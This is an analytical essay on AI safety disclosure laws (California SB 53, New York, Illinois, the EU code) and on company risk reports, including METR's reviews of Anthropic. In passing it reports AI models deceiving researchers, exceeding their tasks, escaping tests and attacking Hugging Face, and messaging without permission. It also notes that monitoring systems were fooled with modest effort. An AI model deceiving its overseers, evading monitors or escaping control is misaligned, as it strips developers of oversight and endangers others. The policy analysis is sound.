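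In *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), Mowshowitz says he had been sceptical of such reports but changed his mind because Anthropic was volunteering alarming information "that it did not have to disclose". His praise assumes that the company did not leave out the worst of it. The admissions make that assumption more plausible, since a company mainly interested in its image could easily have omitted the contractor chats. They do not prove it, because admitting some faults also makes a company look candid about the rest. The report also covered events only up to July 15, a month before it was published and the day before Hugging Face announced the attack.

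The public learned about GPT-6.1 Astra in late September, when *The Wall Street Journal* reported that OpenAI had cancelled the model's planned October launch. Gangwar (2026) reports in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* that the model had failed to follow instructions in internal tests, tried to deceive researchers and acted beyond its assigned tasks. OpenAI had expected it to be much better than GPT-6 Astra at working without human help, the ability that makes such behaviour most dangerous.

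The cancellation is a good sign about OpenAI's internal discipline. The company gave up a nearly finished product while it was releasing new models every few weeks, and the reason was embarrassing to have reported in the press. But system cards customarily accompany launches, so cancelling a launch also means that outsiders don't get one, in a case where the results would be especially instructive. Deciding not to sell a model also doesn't settle whether employees may use it. Charnock and colleagues list that question under governance, and it may matter more than the launch when a model has deceived its testers.

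Companies can use unreleased models to build released ones. If an unreleased model generates flawed training data, the flaws may reach a later model that millions of people use. In October, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation proposed requiring developers to disclose how they use AI to develop new models. The proposal aims to give the federal government a closer look while a task force under Jay Clayton works out its relationship with developers, according to DiMolfetta (2026), in *Policy proposal would require firms to disclose how they use AI*.

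This information also matters for promises companies have already made. For example, Anthropic has promised to delay development if it has a clear lead, but whether that promise applies can depend on whether the pace of AI progress has doubled. In August, Anthropic judged that the pace had not doubled, but added that it was "less confident in this assessment" than before. To tell whether the promise applies, outsiders have to rely mainly on Anthropic's measurements of its own research.

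### Why a longer list of incidents proves little

The public record of AI incidents grew quickly between July and September 2026. It would be natural to conclude that AI systems were becoming more dangerous, or that companies were becoming more honest, but the number of reports cannot show which. An incident enters the record only if it happens, somebody notices it and somebody discloses it:

reports = incidents × share noticed × share of those disclosed

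When the number of publicly disclosed incidents rises, outsiders can't tell from that number alone whether more incidents occurred or developers noticed and disclosed a larger share of them. Suppose, with invented numbers, that developers have 40 incidents in a year, notice a quarter of them and disclose a fifth of those, so the public hears of two. The next year the public hears of twelve. Incidents may have risen sixfold, to 240, with developers noticing and disclosing the same shares as before, which would be alarming. Or there may have been 40 again, with developers noticing half and disclosing 60 percent of those, which would be somewhat reassuring.

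In 2026, AI models probably misbehaved more, and developers probably also looked harder for misbehaviour. Anthropic found the April break-ins only because it went back to search, so closer attention explains part of the increase. Chen also said that OpenAI's models had become more capable faster than the company expected, and that it had lacked the controls to catch their misbehaviour. The reports are hard to count because a single entry in a database run by the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, covers incidents at OpenAI, Meta and Anthropic together (OECD, *Autonomous AI Models Escape Testing, Attack Hugging Face, Prompting US Investigation*, 2026).

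A short list of reported incidents is just as ambiguous, because a developer that has reported nothing may run its tests more safely than OpenAI and Anthropic, or may not have searched its records. Ranking companies by their number of reported incidents would punish those that searched and discourage the others from searching.

Rates are more informative than counts. In its account of the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI published charts of how often agents communicated without permission during a training run, and the rate of severe cases rose. Because OpenAI applied the same monitoring method to the whole run, greater candour cannot explain the rise. The count of 27 summaries in which the Astra-family model told itself to ignore its developers is harder to interpret if readers don't know how many summaries OpenAI checked. An answer to Casar's question about how often internal models exceed their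 limits would also need to state how many models the company monitored, for how long, and how thoroughly.

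## What does mandatory disclosure contribute?

Disclosure laws make it illegal for the largest AI developers to stop publishing a safety framework or to ignore the one they have published. They do much less to strengthen the promises in it, because each developer still writes its own framework. California's law has applied since January 2026. New York's takes effect in January 2027, and Illinois's takes effect in stages starting that month. A European code of practice covers much of what these laws cover.

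### What the rules require

Most of the duties in California's SB 53 fall on "large frontier developers". AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), which reproduces the text, defines these as companies that had more than $500 million in revenue the year before and have trained, or begun to train, a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. The law concerns catastrophic risk, which it defines as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The definition covers only cases where the model contributes by giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading the control of its developer or user.

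New York's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* and Illinois's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, or SB 315, repeat these definitions almost word for word. New York's governor signed the original act in December 2025 and a negotiated amendment in March 2026, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. Illinois followed in July.

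Companies choose whether to sign the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, but the duties behind it come from the EU's AI Act, which binds them either way. Signing is a way to show compliance. The code also sets a standard of quality, which the state laws lack. METR (2025) quotes its first commitment, to adopt a "state-of-the-art" framework, which the code defines as going beyond best practice.

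| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 | EU code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who has the main duties | Developers with a model above 10²⁶ operations and revenue above $500 million | The same, for models developed, deployed or operating in New York | The same as California | Signatories whose models pose "systemic risk", which the AI Act presumes above 10²⁵ operations |
| What the public gets | The framework, and a report with each new frontier model | The same, but the framework must go into "detail" | The same, plus a redacted audit report | Summaries of the framework and model reports, where needed to assess or reduce risk |
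| What only an authority gets | Incident reports, and summaries of risks from internal use, normally every three months | The same | The same | The full framework and model reports |
| Deadline for serious incidents | 15 days after discovery | 72 hours after the developer has reason to believe one occurred | 72 hours, as in New York | Two to 15 days, depending on the harm |
| After a material change to the framework | New text and a justification within 30 days | The same | The same | A changelog with reasons, and the new text to the EU's AI Office within five business days |
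| Whistleblowers | Protection for staff who manage the risk of critical incidents, and an anonymous internal channel | No provision | Much the same as California | A promise not to retaliate |
| Outside checks | None required | None required | Annual independent audit of compliance | Outside evaluation of models, with exceptions |
| Largest fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | The same as New York | 3 percent of worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher, under the AI Act |
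| Start | January 2026 | January 2027 | Registration in January 2027; framework and audits in January 2028 | Duties from August 2025; fines from August 2026 |

The Illinois entries on whistleblowers and fines follow an earlier version of the bill from the Illinois General Assembly. In all three states, a developer must alert the appropriate authority within 24 hours if an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

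A company that trains a frontier model but earns less than $500 million has lighter duties. It must report critical incidents and publish basic facts about each new model, such as its intended uses, and it may not make misleading claims about catastrophic risk. But the fines in these laws apply only to large developers, so a state would need another law to punish a smaller one.

### How a company's promise becomes a legal duty

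SB 53 requires large developers to "write, implement, comply with" and publish a framework. It must describe how the company approaches ten subjects, including capability thresholds, safeguards, the use of outside assessors, the security of unreleased models and the risks of internal use. The law itself does not set a threshold or specify which safeguards are good enough.

Suppose a company writes that outside experts will test every model that crosses its threshold for biological weapons. If it then releases such a model without the tests, it breaks the law, and California's attorney general can sue. If the company had written that it "may" consult outside experts, the same release would be legal. The law therefore makes a precise promise much more valuable to the public, but also much riskier for the company to make.

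In July 2025, two months before California enacted SB 53, Anthropic's *The need for transparency in Frontier AI* proposed a law that would require large developers to publish a framework and system cards, and make it illegal to lie about compliance. Anthropic argued that a legal duty would ensure that voluntary disclosures "could not be withdrawn in the future as models become more powerful". This would counter companies' incentive to publish less as their promises become harder to keep. Anthropic had an interest in the outcome. It already published most of what it wanted the law to require, so the law would have required little change from it and more from rivals that published less.

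However, the law makes companies keep publishing frameworks but doesn't stop them from weakening those frameworks. SB 53 was already in force in February 2026, when Anthropic dropped its central promise to pause. A developer may weaken even the framework it uses to comply with the law, provided that it publishes the new text and a justification within 30 days. As worded, the law would let a developer change a rule, release a model under the new one and tell the public up to 30 days later. Zhu proposed that the justification identify every change, but the law doesn't require this.

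The California Report, by Bommasani and colleagues, called its approach "trust but verify". *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on putting SB 53 into practice, explains the reasoning. If policymakers regulate AI early, they may entrench rules that do not work, but if they wait for better evidence, they may leave people exposed to serious harm. SB 53 is meant to produce that evidence. Companies have most of the technical expertise, so the state trusts them to design their own safety practices and disclose the results, and public bodies then check the claims.

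California's law relies much more on trusting what developers disclose than on checking it. According to an analysis for the California State Assembly, a mid-2025 draft would have required annual outside audits from 2030, when more auditors would be available. The enacted law has no such requirement. It requires the state's Office of Emergency Services to review incident reports, but does not give the office the power to inspect a model or order a test. Singer and colleagues accept that California needs to strengthen its system for evaluating models. Several people who worked on their report have since joined Anthropic, OpenAI or the emergency office, so they know the subject well but have a stake in it.

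Illinois has gone further by requiring audits of large developers from 2028. The auditor will see unredacted versions of everything the developer publishes under the law and report on whether the developer has substantially complied. The auditor and the developer may not have a financial interest in each other, and the audit fee cannot depend on the result. But the auditor checks compliance with the law, which leaves the content of the framework to the developer, so a company with a weak framework could pass every year.

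### What the law would have changed in earlier cases

SB 53 requires a developer to publish its report before or on the day it deploys a new frontier model, and "deploy" means making the model available to outsiders for use. The law makes no exception for releases that a company labels experimental. If it had been in force, xAI could not have waited six weeks after releasing Grok 4 to publish a model card. Google could not have waited three weeks after releasing Gemini 2.5 Pro, if that model had been above the computing threshold.

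OpenAI might still have been able to release GPT-4.1 without a card. The duty covers new frontier models and substantially modified ones, and developers explain in their own frameworks how they decide which modifications are substantial. The law would also do little about thin reports. It requires only summaries of the risk assessments, their results, the role of outside evaluators and other steps the company took under its framework, all of which could fit in a seven-page card.

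A fixed deadline also makes a missing report easier to interpret. Under SB 53, a large developer that releases a new frontier model without publishing any report has broken the law, whatever the reason.

SB 53 also helps employees who report that their company has released a model in breach of its own safety policy, because the breach now violates the law if the broken promise is in the framework the act requires. The act's new whistleblower protections cover only staff responsible for assessing or managing the risk of critical incidents, but it preserves other employees' rights to report violations under California's general whistleblower law. The new protections cover reports to the attorney general, federal authorities and certain people inside the company, but not to journalists.

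### The dispute over OpenAI's risk tiers

In September 2026, a dispute arose over whether OpenAI had followed its *Frontier Governance Framework*, which it published in May as its framework for the purposes of SB 53. The framework covers four categories of risk: cyberattacks; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; harmful manipulation; and loss of control. For most of these, it defines three tiers of rising danger. For example, a model is in the second tier for loss of control if it does complex, sustained work about as well as a human expert and can reliably evade detection, even by monitors that read its reasoning.

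Nolan and Forlini (2026) reported on September 14, in *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*, that the Midas Project had accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53 at least three times that year. OpenAI had released a preview of GPT-5.6 in June, the full model in July and GPT-6 Astra in September. None of the system cards assigned the model a tier in any category.

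OpenAI said it was "confident" it had complied. It pointed to its system cards and said the older Preparedness Framework remained the foundation of its approach, while the new document explained how its practices fit particular legal requirements. OpenAI had tested the models under the Preparedness Framework. The Midas Project replied, in effect, that this was the wrong framework because it includes no assessment of loss of control.

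Comparing the two frameworks with the Astra card shows that the complaint is much stronger for some categories than for others.

| Category | Tiers in the legal framework | What the Astra card reported | Strength of the complaint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyberattacks | Three; the top one has almost the same wording as "Critical" | Critical | Weak, because readers can work out the tier |
| Chemical and biological weapons | Three; the second closely matches "High" | High | Weak, for the same reason |
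| Loss of control | Three, based on autonomy and the ability to deceive | Tests of alignment and of how well people can monitor the model's reasoning, with no tier | Strong |
| Harmful manipulation | None yet; OpenAI calls its approach "exploratory" | No tier | Weak, because there was no tier to assign |

OpenAI's best defence is the wording of its document. The company promises to estimate risks with the tiers only "where appropriate and practicable", and it describes most of the loss-of-control tiers as exploratory. In the chapter on risk assessment, it presents the tiers as a way to make decisions and does not promise to publish them.

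But SB 53 separately requires a large developer to publish, with each new frontier model, a summary of the catastrophic risk assessments it conducted under its framework and their results. OpenAI writes in its framework that it currently estimates the severity and probability of harm from loss of control, and that it reviews the tiers for each category when deciding whether the remaining risk is acceptable. If it did this for Astra, it should have published a summary of the result. Otherwise, it seems to have departed from its framework, unless a tier was neither appropriate nor practicable for Astra even though related models had recently escaped a test. OpenAI could argue that the alignment results in the card were a sufficient summary, and a court might accept that, but readers still could not learn from the card how much danger OpenAI thought Astra posed through loss of control.

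The dispute resembles the one in February over GPT-5.3-Codex, when the Midas Project also accused OpenAI of violating SB 53 (Fortune, 2026). In both cases OpenAI wrote the rule, interpreted it and judged that it had complied. Tyler Johnston of the Midas Project told Nolan and Forlini that the law lets companies choose their own rules but then requires them to follow those rules. This arrangement works only if someone outside the company can tell when a rule applies.

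### California's lawsuit

Only the attorney general, Rob Bonta, can sue for fines under SB 53. He has sued OpenAI, but the case does not settle the dispute over the tiers. His office had opened a formal investigation into the attack on Hugging Face in August. The California Attorney General's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026) announced a subpoena at the end of September and said the office was monitoring the whole industry's compliance with state law. Barmann's *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance,' Lack of Oversight* (2026) reports that the state filed suit in San Francisco on November 16.

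The heading of California Attorney General Bonta's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the state's laws on unfair competition and public nuisance, not SB 53. Bonta accuses OpenAI of assuring the public that it tested experimental models under strict control while it ignored or missed signs that they had escaped, and of failing to follow its own internal policies. The alleged conduct is close to what SB 53 prohibits. Bonta may have used older laws because SB 53 provides only for fines, and he also wants a court to order OpenAI to change what it does.

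The complaint also says that OpenAI recently admitted to Bonta's office that it had lost control of its AI agents more than 80 times during testing. That is far more incidents than OpenAI had described in public, though the complaint's opening does not define a loss of control, and many of the cases may have been minor. Bonta also alleges that the company refused to give details of all the incidents and answered his subpoenas mostly with blog posts, other public material and redacted messages. No court has yet tested these allegations.

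If the figure is right, it suggests that an official investigation can add to what a developer discloses voluntarily. OpenAI had published its own disclosure rules in September, but the public learned the figure from the attorney general's complaint. OpenAI may have given it to his office voluntarily or under legal pressure, but regular reporting under SB 53 might never have produced it.

### What stays out of public view

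SB 53 defines critical safety incidents so narrowly that most of the events of 2026 may not qualify. An incident counts if someone dies or is injured because a person stole or tampered with a model's weights or because a developer lost control of a model, or if a catastrophic risk becomes actual harm. It also counts if a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk, unless this happens in a test designed to provoke such deception.

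No injuries were reported in the attack on Hugging Face, and nothing suggests it caused damage on the scale of $1 billion. Only the rule on deception could plausibly apply, and OpenAI could dispute whether the attack met all of that rule's conditions. If it did not, the 15-day deadline never started. New York and Illinois have shorter deadlines but use the same definition, so they would receive reports of the same few incidents sooner.

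The public does not see the incident reports that developers must file. All three states exempt these reports from their public records laws, along with the summaries of risks from internal use. Starting in January 2027, California's emergency office must publish an annual report of combined, anonymized information. Legislators may learn from it that a kind of incident is becoming common, but it cannot help anyone hold a particular company to its promises because it will not identify which company had an incident.

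The summaries on internal use still provide information about models that never get a system card. If a developer keeps using a cancelled model such as GPT-6.1 Astra internally, it must tell the state about any catastrophic risk it has assessed. California lets the developer replace the three-month schedule for these summaries with another "reasonable" one, while New York requires the state to agree to the change.

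SB 53 leaves several important terms undefined. It requires a justification for a "material" change to a framework and a new report for a "substantially modified" model, and it calls for developers to review risks before using a model "extensively" inside the company, but it doesn't specify how to measure any of these. Singer and colleagues write that California also still has to decide how detailed a framework must be. New York may settle such questions more easily because its act creates an office in the state's Department of Financial Services that can write detailed rules and consider further reporting requirements without waiting for a new law.

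### The framework the law covers and the framework it does not

OpenAI now has two public frameworks, the Preparedness Framework and one it wrote for SB 53, and the law requires it to comply with the second. When it announced the new framework, OpenAI said that the Preparedness Framework still defines its approach to the most serious risks and includes practices that go beyond legal requirements. In the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI promises to halt further development of a Critical model until it has specified adequate safeguards. The legal framework's chapter on risk says that OpenAI will not deploy a model if the remaining risk is unacceptable, but the chapter has no equivalent promise to halt development.

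On this reading, OpenAI could break or delete its promise to halt without violating the duty to follow its framework. But SB 53 also bans misleading statements about any aspect of how a developer manages catastrophic risk. The state could therefore sue if OpenAI falsely told the public that it had halted development, though probably not if it openly announced that it would no longer halt.

There may be legitimate reasons for this arrangement. The two documents have different purposes, and the legal framework is broader in one respect: it covers harms involving more than 50 deaths, while the Preparedness Framework is concerned with thousands. A company might also experiment with ambitious commitments only if it cannot be fined for missing them. If the law covered every safety promise a company made, its lawyers would advise it to make fewer. Yet separate documents leave the most demanding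 promises voluntary, and readers have to know which document contains which promise. Anthropic likewise keeps some of its security commitments in a separate compliance document.

The EU code also requires a Safety and Security Framework, and OpenAI describes its legal framework as the "publicly available summary" of that document. EU officials can therefore compare the company's conduct with a fuller text than customers or journalists can see.

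### Fines and incentives

The fines are small for companies of this size. Only developers that earn at least $500 million a year can be fined, and the maximum of $1 million per violation is 0.2 percent of that. If a court agreed with the Midas Project about all three models and counted each release as one violation, OpenAI would owe California at most $3 million.

Suppose that running a promised test would delay a release by two weeks and cost a developer $20 million, and that the developer cares only about that cost and the fine. California's maximum fine would not deter it from skipping the test, even if the state were certain to find out and win in court. IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, notes that New York's original act allowed penalties of up to $10 million for a first offence and $30 million for later ones. A $30 million fine would deter a repeat offender if the chance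 of paying it were above two thirds. Under the EU's rule, a company with $10 billion in revenue could owe $300 million, so a chance of about 7 percent would be enough to deter it.

The legal duty can still matter more than the fine. A finding that a company broke a safety law could worry customers and investors, give plaintiffs evidence for other lawsuits and embarrass executives who had promised to comply. The duty also gives safety staff a stronger argument, because an objection that a plan is illegal is harder to overrule than an objection that it is unwise. In the simple model of a costly promise, the law makes it more likely that a breach becomes visible and that someone responds, but adds only a little to the direct loss.

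Mandatory disclosure also gives companies a reason to promise less, because a prosecutor can hold a developer to a numerical threshold and a fixed test but to very little if the developer only promises to act "as appropriate". The phrase "where appropriate and practicable" in OpenAI's framework may reflect honest uncertainty about new kinds of risk, but it also protects the company in the dispute over the tiers. A requirement for minimum content could reduce this problem, but officials would then have to decide which tests matter.

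### Objections to disclosure laws

Companies have to pay people to write reports, track deadlines and answer regulators, and small developers can least afford this. The state laws largely spare them by reserving the expensive duties for companies with more than $500 million in revenue, five times the threshold Anthropic had offered as an example. A developer can also meet the reporting duty with its ordinary system card, so companies that already publish a good one have only modest extra work.

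Complying with several laws costs more, since a developer may have to report the same incident to offices in three states on different deadlines. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), a law firm alert, describes the three laws as using the same core template, which limits the duplication. Each also allows a developer to satisfy some or all of its requirements by following federal rules that the state accepts as equivalent. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* explains that in Illinois the federal rules would also have to include independent audits.

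The leading companies do not act as if the burden were heavy. The Daily Herald reported that OpenAI and Anthropic both supported the Illinois bill, which the state's House passed unanimously. MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight* reports that OpenAI has endorsed the shared approach as the basis for a national standard, which it calls "reverse federalism". Their support could mean that the rules are sensible and easy to comply with, or that the rules require little beyond what these companies already do and the companies prefer them to something stricter.

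Critics can also object that disclosure helps attackers. A developer that describes its safeguards in detail may show a criminal how to avoid them, and a state office that collects confidential reports becomes a target for spies. The laws let companies redact trade secrets and anything that would endanger security or public safety. A company has to describe and justify each redaction as far as it safely can and keep the full text for five years, so an investigator could later check whether it had hidden a security problem or just something embarrassing. California also requires its emergency office to restrict reports on internal use to staff who need to see them. These protections are reasonable, but they work by giving the public less information, which weakens the case that the laws let outsiders check a company's promises.

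The remaining worry is that legislators know too little to write good rules. Anthropic warned that rigid government standards would be counterproductive because evaluation methods go out of date within months. OpenAI's framework partly supports this. The company has not yet worked out how to define tiers for harmful manipulation, so a law that required them might produce meaningless numbers. SB 53 avoids the problem by requiring companies to report and follow their own methods, without prescribing them.

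It still had to choose a threshold. Computing power is easy to measure in advance, but a company may learn to build a dangerous model with less of it, and the law would then not cover that model. SB 53 requires California's Department of Technology to review the definitions every year, starting by January 2027, and recommend changes. The legislature would still have to enact any changes, and even an annual review may be slow for AI that improves quickly.

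### Federal law and investors

Congress could pre-empt the state laws by passing a federal law that overrides them. SB 53 does not apply where federal law pre-empts it or where it strictly conflicts with a developer's contract with a federal agency. When New York enacted its law in December 2025, IAPP reported that the White House had just issued an executive order that relied on Justice Department lawsuits and cuts to federal broadband funding to oppose state AI laws. An executive order cannot repeal a state law by itself, but a successful lawsuit could block one.

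Neither threat appears to have removed these laws by late 2026. Capitol News Illinois reported that when Governor JB Pritzker signed the Illinois law in July, he complained that Congress and the president had been unwilling to pass anything similar. When Gavin Newsom signed SB 53, he also pointed to the lack of a comprehensive federal framework and presented the law as a blueprint for other states, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*. In November, Singer and colleagues were still writing about how California should implement its law and what the federal government could learn from it.

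Securities law is another possible source of mandatory disclosure. A company that sells shares to the American public has to describe the risks that matter to investors, and shareholders it misleads can sue and could win far more than $1 million. So far there is little sign that these rules produce useful safety information. Few of the publicly traded AI developers that Saeri and colleagues examined acknowledged misalignment as a risk. Investors mainly need to know what a danger could cost the company, and the company can warn them about lawsuits and new regulation without revealing whether a particular model passed its tests.

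## What does voluntary disclosure add, and who can check it?

The public learns from voluntary disclosure how developers weigh the risks of their models, which safeguards have failed and how people misuse their products. The law requires companies to publish little of this. Outsiders can check some of it, but the most thorough reviews so far have needed the developer's invitation, and in at least one case the developer could have stopped the reviewer from publishing.

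### What companies share beyond their legal duties

California receives summaries of the risks from a developer's internal use of its models, but the public does not see them. Anthropic's public risk reports discuss some of the same risks, and readers can compare one report with the next. In August 2026, for example, the company changed its February rating of the risk from chemical and biological weapons from "very low" to "low", as The Next Web reported. The original rating had not considered the platforms on which contractors chatted with its models, and Anthropic had since discovered that its filters had been off there. It had a model search the unfiltered chats, and its staff read the 62 flagged transcripts that came from neither its own teams nor deliberate attempts to test the safeguards. They found no clearly concerning misuse, but the company now considered it more likely that it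 had similar problems it did not know about.

Anthropic's Frontier Safety Roadmap lists safety goals that the company has promised to grade openly. One goal is to make its own testers better at finding ways around its safeguards than all the participants in its bug bounty programmes, which pay outsiders to report such flaws. Readers can later ask whether outsiders are still finding flaws that the staff missed. Anthropic grades its own progress, but it promises to keep old versions of the Roadmap online and to discuss missed goals in its risk reports, so it would struggle to replace a hard goal with an easy one unnoticed.

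Anthropic publishes threat-intelligence reports about people it has caught misusing its models. *AI Transparency Starts With the Audience* (Allison-Hope and Wallace, 2026) lists cases from the September 2026 edition, including weapons guidance software in Yemen and a surveillance system that monitored about 25 million SIM cards in Mali. Other cases involved scientists who used the company's models to develop biological weapons, according to the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic sounds alarm on AI models being misused to develop biological weapons*. Governments and rival developers can look for the same activity on their own systems, but they cannot tell how much misuse Anthropic failed to catch.

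OpenAI's November 2026 model card for an image classifier is a rare example of a company publishing how well one safeguard works. The classifier estimates whether an image shows child sexual abuse, so that platforms and investigators can find material nobody has identified before. *OpenAI’s Model Card is a Great Step Forward for Child Safety* (Rodriguez, Matias and colleagues, 2026) reports that the classifier's main signal caught about 61 percent of abuse images tagged as showing Black people, and between 84.5 and 90.3 percent for the other racial groups. An organisation that uses the classifier can lower its threshold or add human review to compensate. Other makers publish no such results, so the organisation cannot find out whether a competing product is fairer, and OpenAI has taken the criticism for a problem that its competitors may share.

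Companies can also answer a common set of questions. In February 2025 the OECD launched a voluntary reporting framework for the Hiroshima Process, an effort by the G7 countries to agree on good conduct for AI developers. The OECD's *From “black box AI” to operational AI transparency* lists the framework's topics as identifying risks, testing, safeguards, monitoring, incidents, accountability and marking AI-generated content. Twenty organisations in seven countries answered in the first year, including Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. The OECD found from the answers that larger technology firms tended to have more advanced practices, and that few companies beyond some of the largest used tools such as watermarks. Readers can compare companies' answers on the same subject, but the companies write the answers themselves, and those with the most to hide can choose not to take part.

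| Disclosure | Promised schedule | How the company could stop | Would outsiders notice? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's risk reports | Every three to six months | Revise its policy, with the board's approval | Yes, from the new policy or a missed date |
| Anthropic's graded goals | Each risk report covers missed goals | Revise the goals or the policy | Yes, if they compare the old and new Roadmaps |
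| Anthropic's threat-intelligence reports | None in its safety framework | Publish nothing | Only after a long silence |
| OpenAI's classifier results | None | Release the next version without them | Yes, but mainly people who use the classifier |
| Answers to the Hiroshima questions | None that binds a company | Decline to answer | Yes, from its absence in a later round |

Allison-Hope and Wallace want AI companies to report on a predictable schedule and in a comparable format, as they do in their financial accounts. Wallace works for the Partnership on AI, a nonprofit that has drafted similar recommendations, but the table supports their argument. Only the risk reports have a firm schedule, and only the Hiroshima answers follow a format that several companies share.

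### How Anthropic produces a risk report

Under version 3.4 of its policy, Anthropic has to publish a risk report every three to six months, whether or not it has released a new model. Each report describes the situation on a "coverage date" up to 30 days before publication. Anthropic added this allowance in July 2026, saying it would make thorough reports easier to write, and in August it used the full 30 days.

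A report covers every public model, as well as internal models that Anthropic has determined could pose significantly greater risks from misalignment or automated research than the models in an earlier report. These include, at a minimum, any model it uses for large-scale, fully autonomous research. If Anthropic makes such a determination between reports, it must publish an analysis of the model within 30 days. The 30 days start only when Anthropic makes the determination, so a slow assessment delays disclosure.

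For each danger, the company describes its test results and safeguards, estimates the risk that remains and explains whether the benefits justify it. It must also discuss any safeguard that changed or lapsed since the previous report, and any risky internal model that staff began using in that time. Anthropic's experts write the draft and colleagues criticise it. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of carrying out the policy, then approve the report and send it with the criticisms to the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust.

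The policy allows Anthropic to redact material to comply with the law, to protect its intellectual property, public safety or someone's privacy, or for other reasons. Since July, Anthropic has had to disclose that each redaction exists, and it aims to give a brief reason. Its February report, the first under the new policy, had already disclosed a redaction in the table of contents, where one entry reads "[Appendix redacted]".

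At least 200 employees see the full text, and other staff with regular clearance see a version with minimal redactions. Until July, the policy gave the full text to everyone with regular clearance. Anthropic said some information had become too sensitive to share so widely as the company grew. The change is a sensible precaution against leaks and spies, but it reduces the number of readers the policy relies on to object if the public version hides too much.

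External review is compulsory only for reports on "highly capable" models, those that cross Anthropic's threshold for automating AI research. The report must also be so heavily redacted that a reader of the public version could not meaningfully judge its conclusions. The chief executive, the Responsible Scaling Officer, the board or the Trust can each declare that the redactions are that extensive. A model that is extremely dangerous in biology would not trigger a compulsory review unless it also crossed the research threshold. The Trust can request a review of any report, but it had not done so for the August report, which concerned both biological safeguards and break-ins by Anthropic's models.

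When a review takes place, the reviewers must be experts with no financial interest in Anthropic and no close personal ties to its staff. They receive the report within a week of the board receiving it, redacted only as needed to comply with the law or protect Anthropic's legal rights. Anthropic asks them to comment publicly within 30 days. They assess the evidence, the reasoning and the redactions. They may not reveal confidential details such as a model's size or cost, but they can otherwise publish what they like, including complaints about Anthropic's conduct.

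### What reviewers have found

METR has reviewed several of Anthropic's risk assessments. In October 2025, METR (2025) published its review of a pilot report on the risk that Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 would sabotage human efforts in ways that contributed to a later catastrophe. Anthropic had called this risk "very low but not negligible". Anthropic (2025) showed METR all the redacted text and asked whether the redactions were appropriate. In March 2026, METR judged in its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) that Anthropic had, in general, clearly presented its evidence about a later model, Claude Opus 4.6, though more analysis would help in some places.

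METR was much more critical of the February 2026 risk report. In it, Anthropic argued that Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. Most of Anthropic's tests of this ability had become too easy, so the company relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees. The crucial question was whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the software around it.

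METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) explains why the survey could not support such a strong conclusion. The most reassuring answer was "Unlikely", which meant a chance below 50 percent. If all 16 employees had put the chance at 40 percent, they would all have picked that answer, and Anthropic could have reported unanimous agreement. The wording may also have influenced the employees' answers, since the question appeared in a table about abilities "we don't expect to see".

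Five employees at first gave more worrying answers. Anthropic contacted them to clarify their answers, then reported that no participant believed the model met the threshold. METR learned from Anthropic that one of the five had never directly answered the question. METR had no reason to think the company had strongly pressured anyone, though it saw only summaries of the conversations. It also pointed out that the danger could exist without full automation, because AI could speed up research dramatically while people still chose its direction.

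METR still agreed that the risk was very low, based largely on its own tests and the lack of credible reports, after months of public use, that Opus 4.6 had automated any dangerous field. METR (2026) wrote that it "would likely disagree" with Anthropic based on the evidence in the report alone. Anthropic therefore seems to have reached the right conclusion without giving enough evidence for it in the report, and some of the best evidence appeared only after those months of use.

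Privileged access also let METR discover that one person's survey answer was missing, which a reader of the public documents could not have known. Anyone could have noticed that the survey was small, and Anthropic had disclosed the five unusual answers in the model's system card. METR expected Anthropic to correct the omission, so it dropped that complaint from a second version of its review.

METR had less freedom than version 3.4 promises reviewers. Anthropic could redact sensitive information from the review and could veto its publication. It did neither. Anthropic had also let METR say publicly that a review was under way, so a veto would have been noticeable. METR says it wants to remove the general veto in future. The work took about two months, from early March to early May, which suggests Anthropic's 30-day target may be optimistic.

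The biggest known error in the February report was in its assessment of biological risk, which METR had not reviewed. A reviewer might well have missed it anyway, since Anthropic did not yet know that its filters were off on the contractor platforms. Reading a report closely, even without redactions, helps reviewers find weak arguments but is unlikely to reveal faults that the company has not noticed.

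Reviewers can find more if they work with the company's systems themselves. METR (2026) reported in its June progress report that its employee who attacked Anthropic's monitoring systems disabled or fooled them with modest effort. METR added that the monitors would have caught him almost immediately if they had also read his notes and brainstorming, and concluded that it would be very hard for current models to do the same. Readers could not have learned either finding from Anthropic's documents.

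In August, as an unusual substitute for outside review, Anthropic gave Claude Mythos 5 access to internal messages, documents and code and asked it to look for misleading statements and unjustified redactions in part of the draft. In a review that took 24 minutes, the model called the text candid but one section "more reassuring than the full record supports". It also objected that Anthropic had completely redacted one of the incidents most informative about the model's alignment. Anthropic published these criticisms and called them fair. A company's own model is not independent, especially when the report is about that family of models, but this one read records that no outsider had seen. Its criticisms give the Trust a good reason to have a person check the redacted incident.

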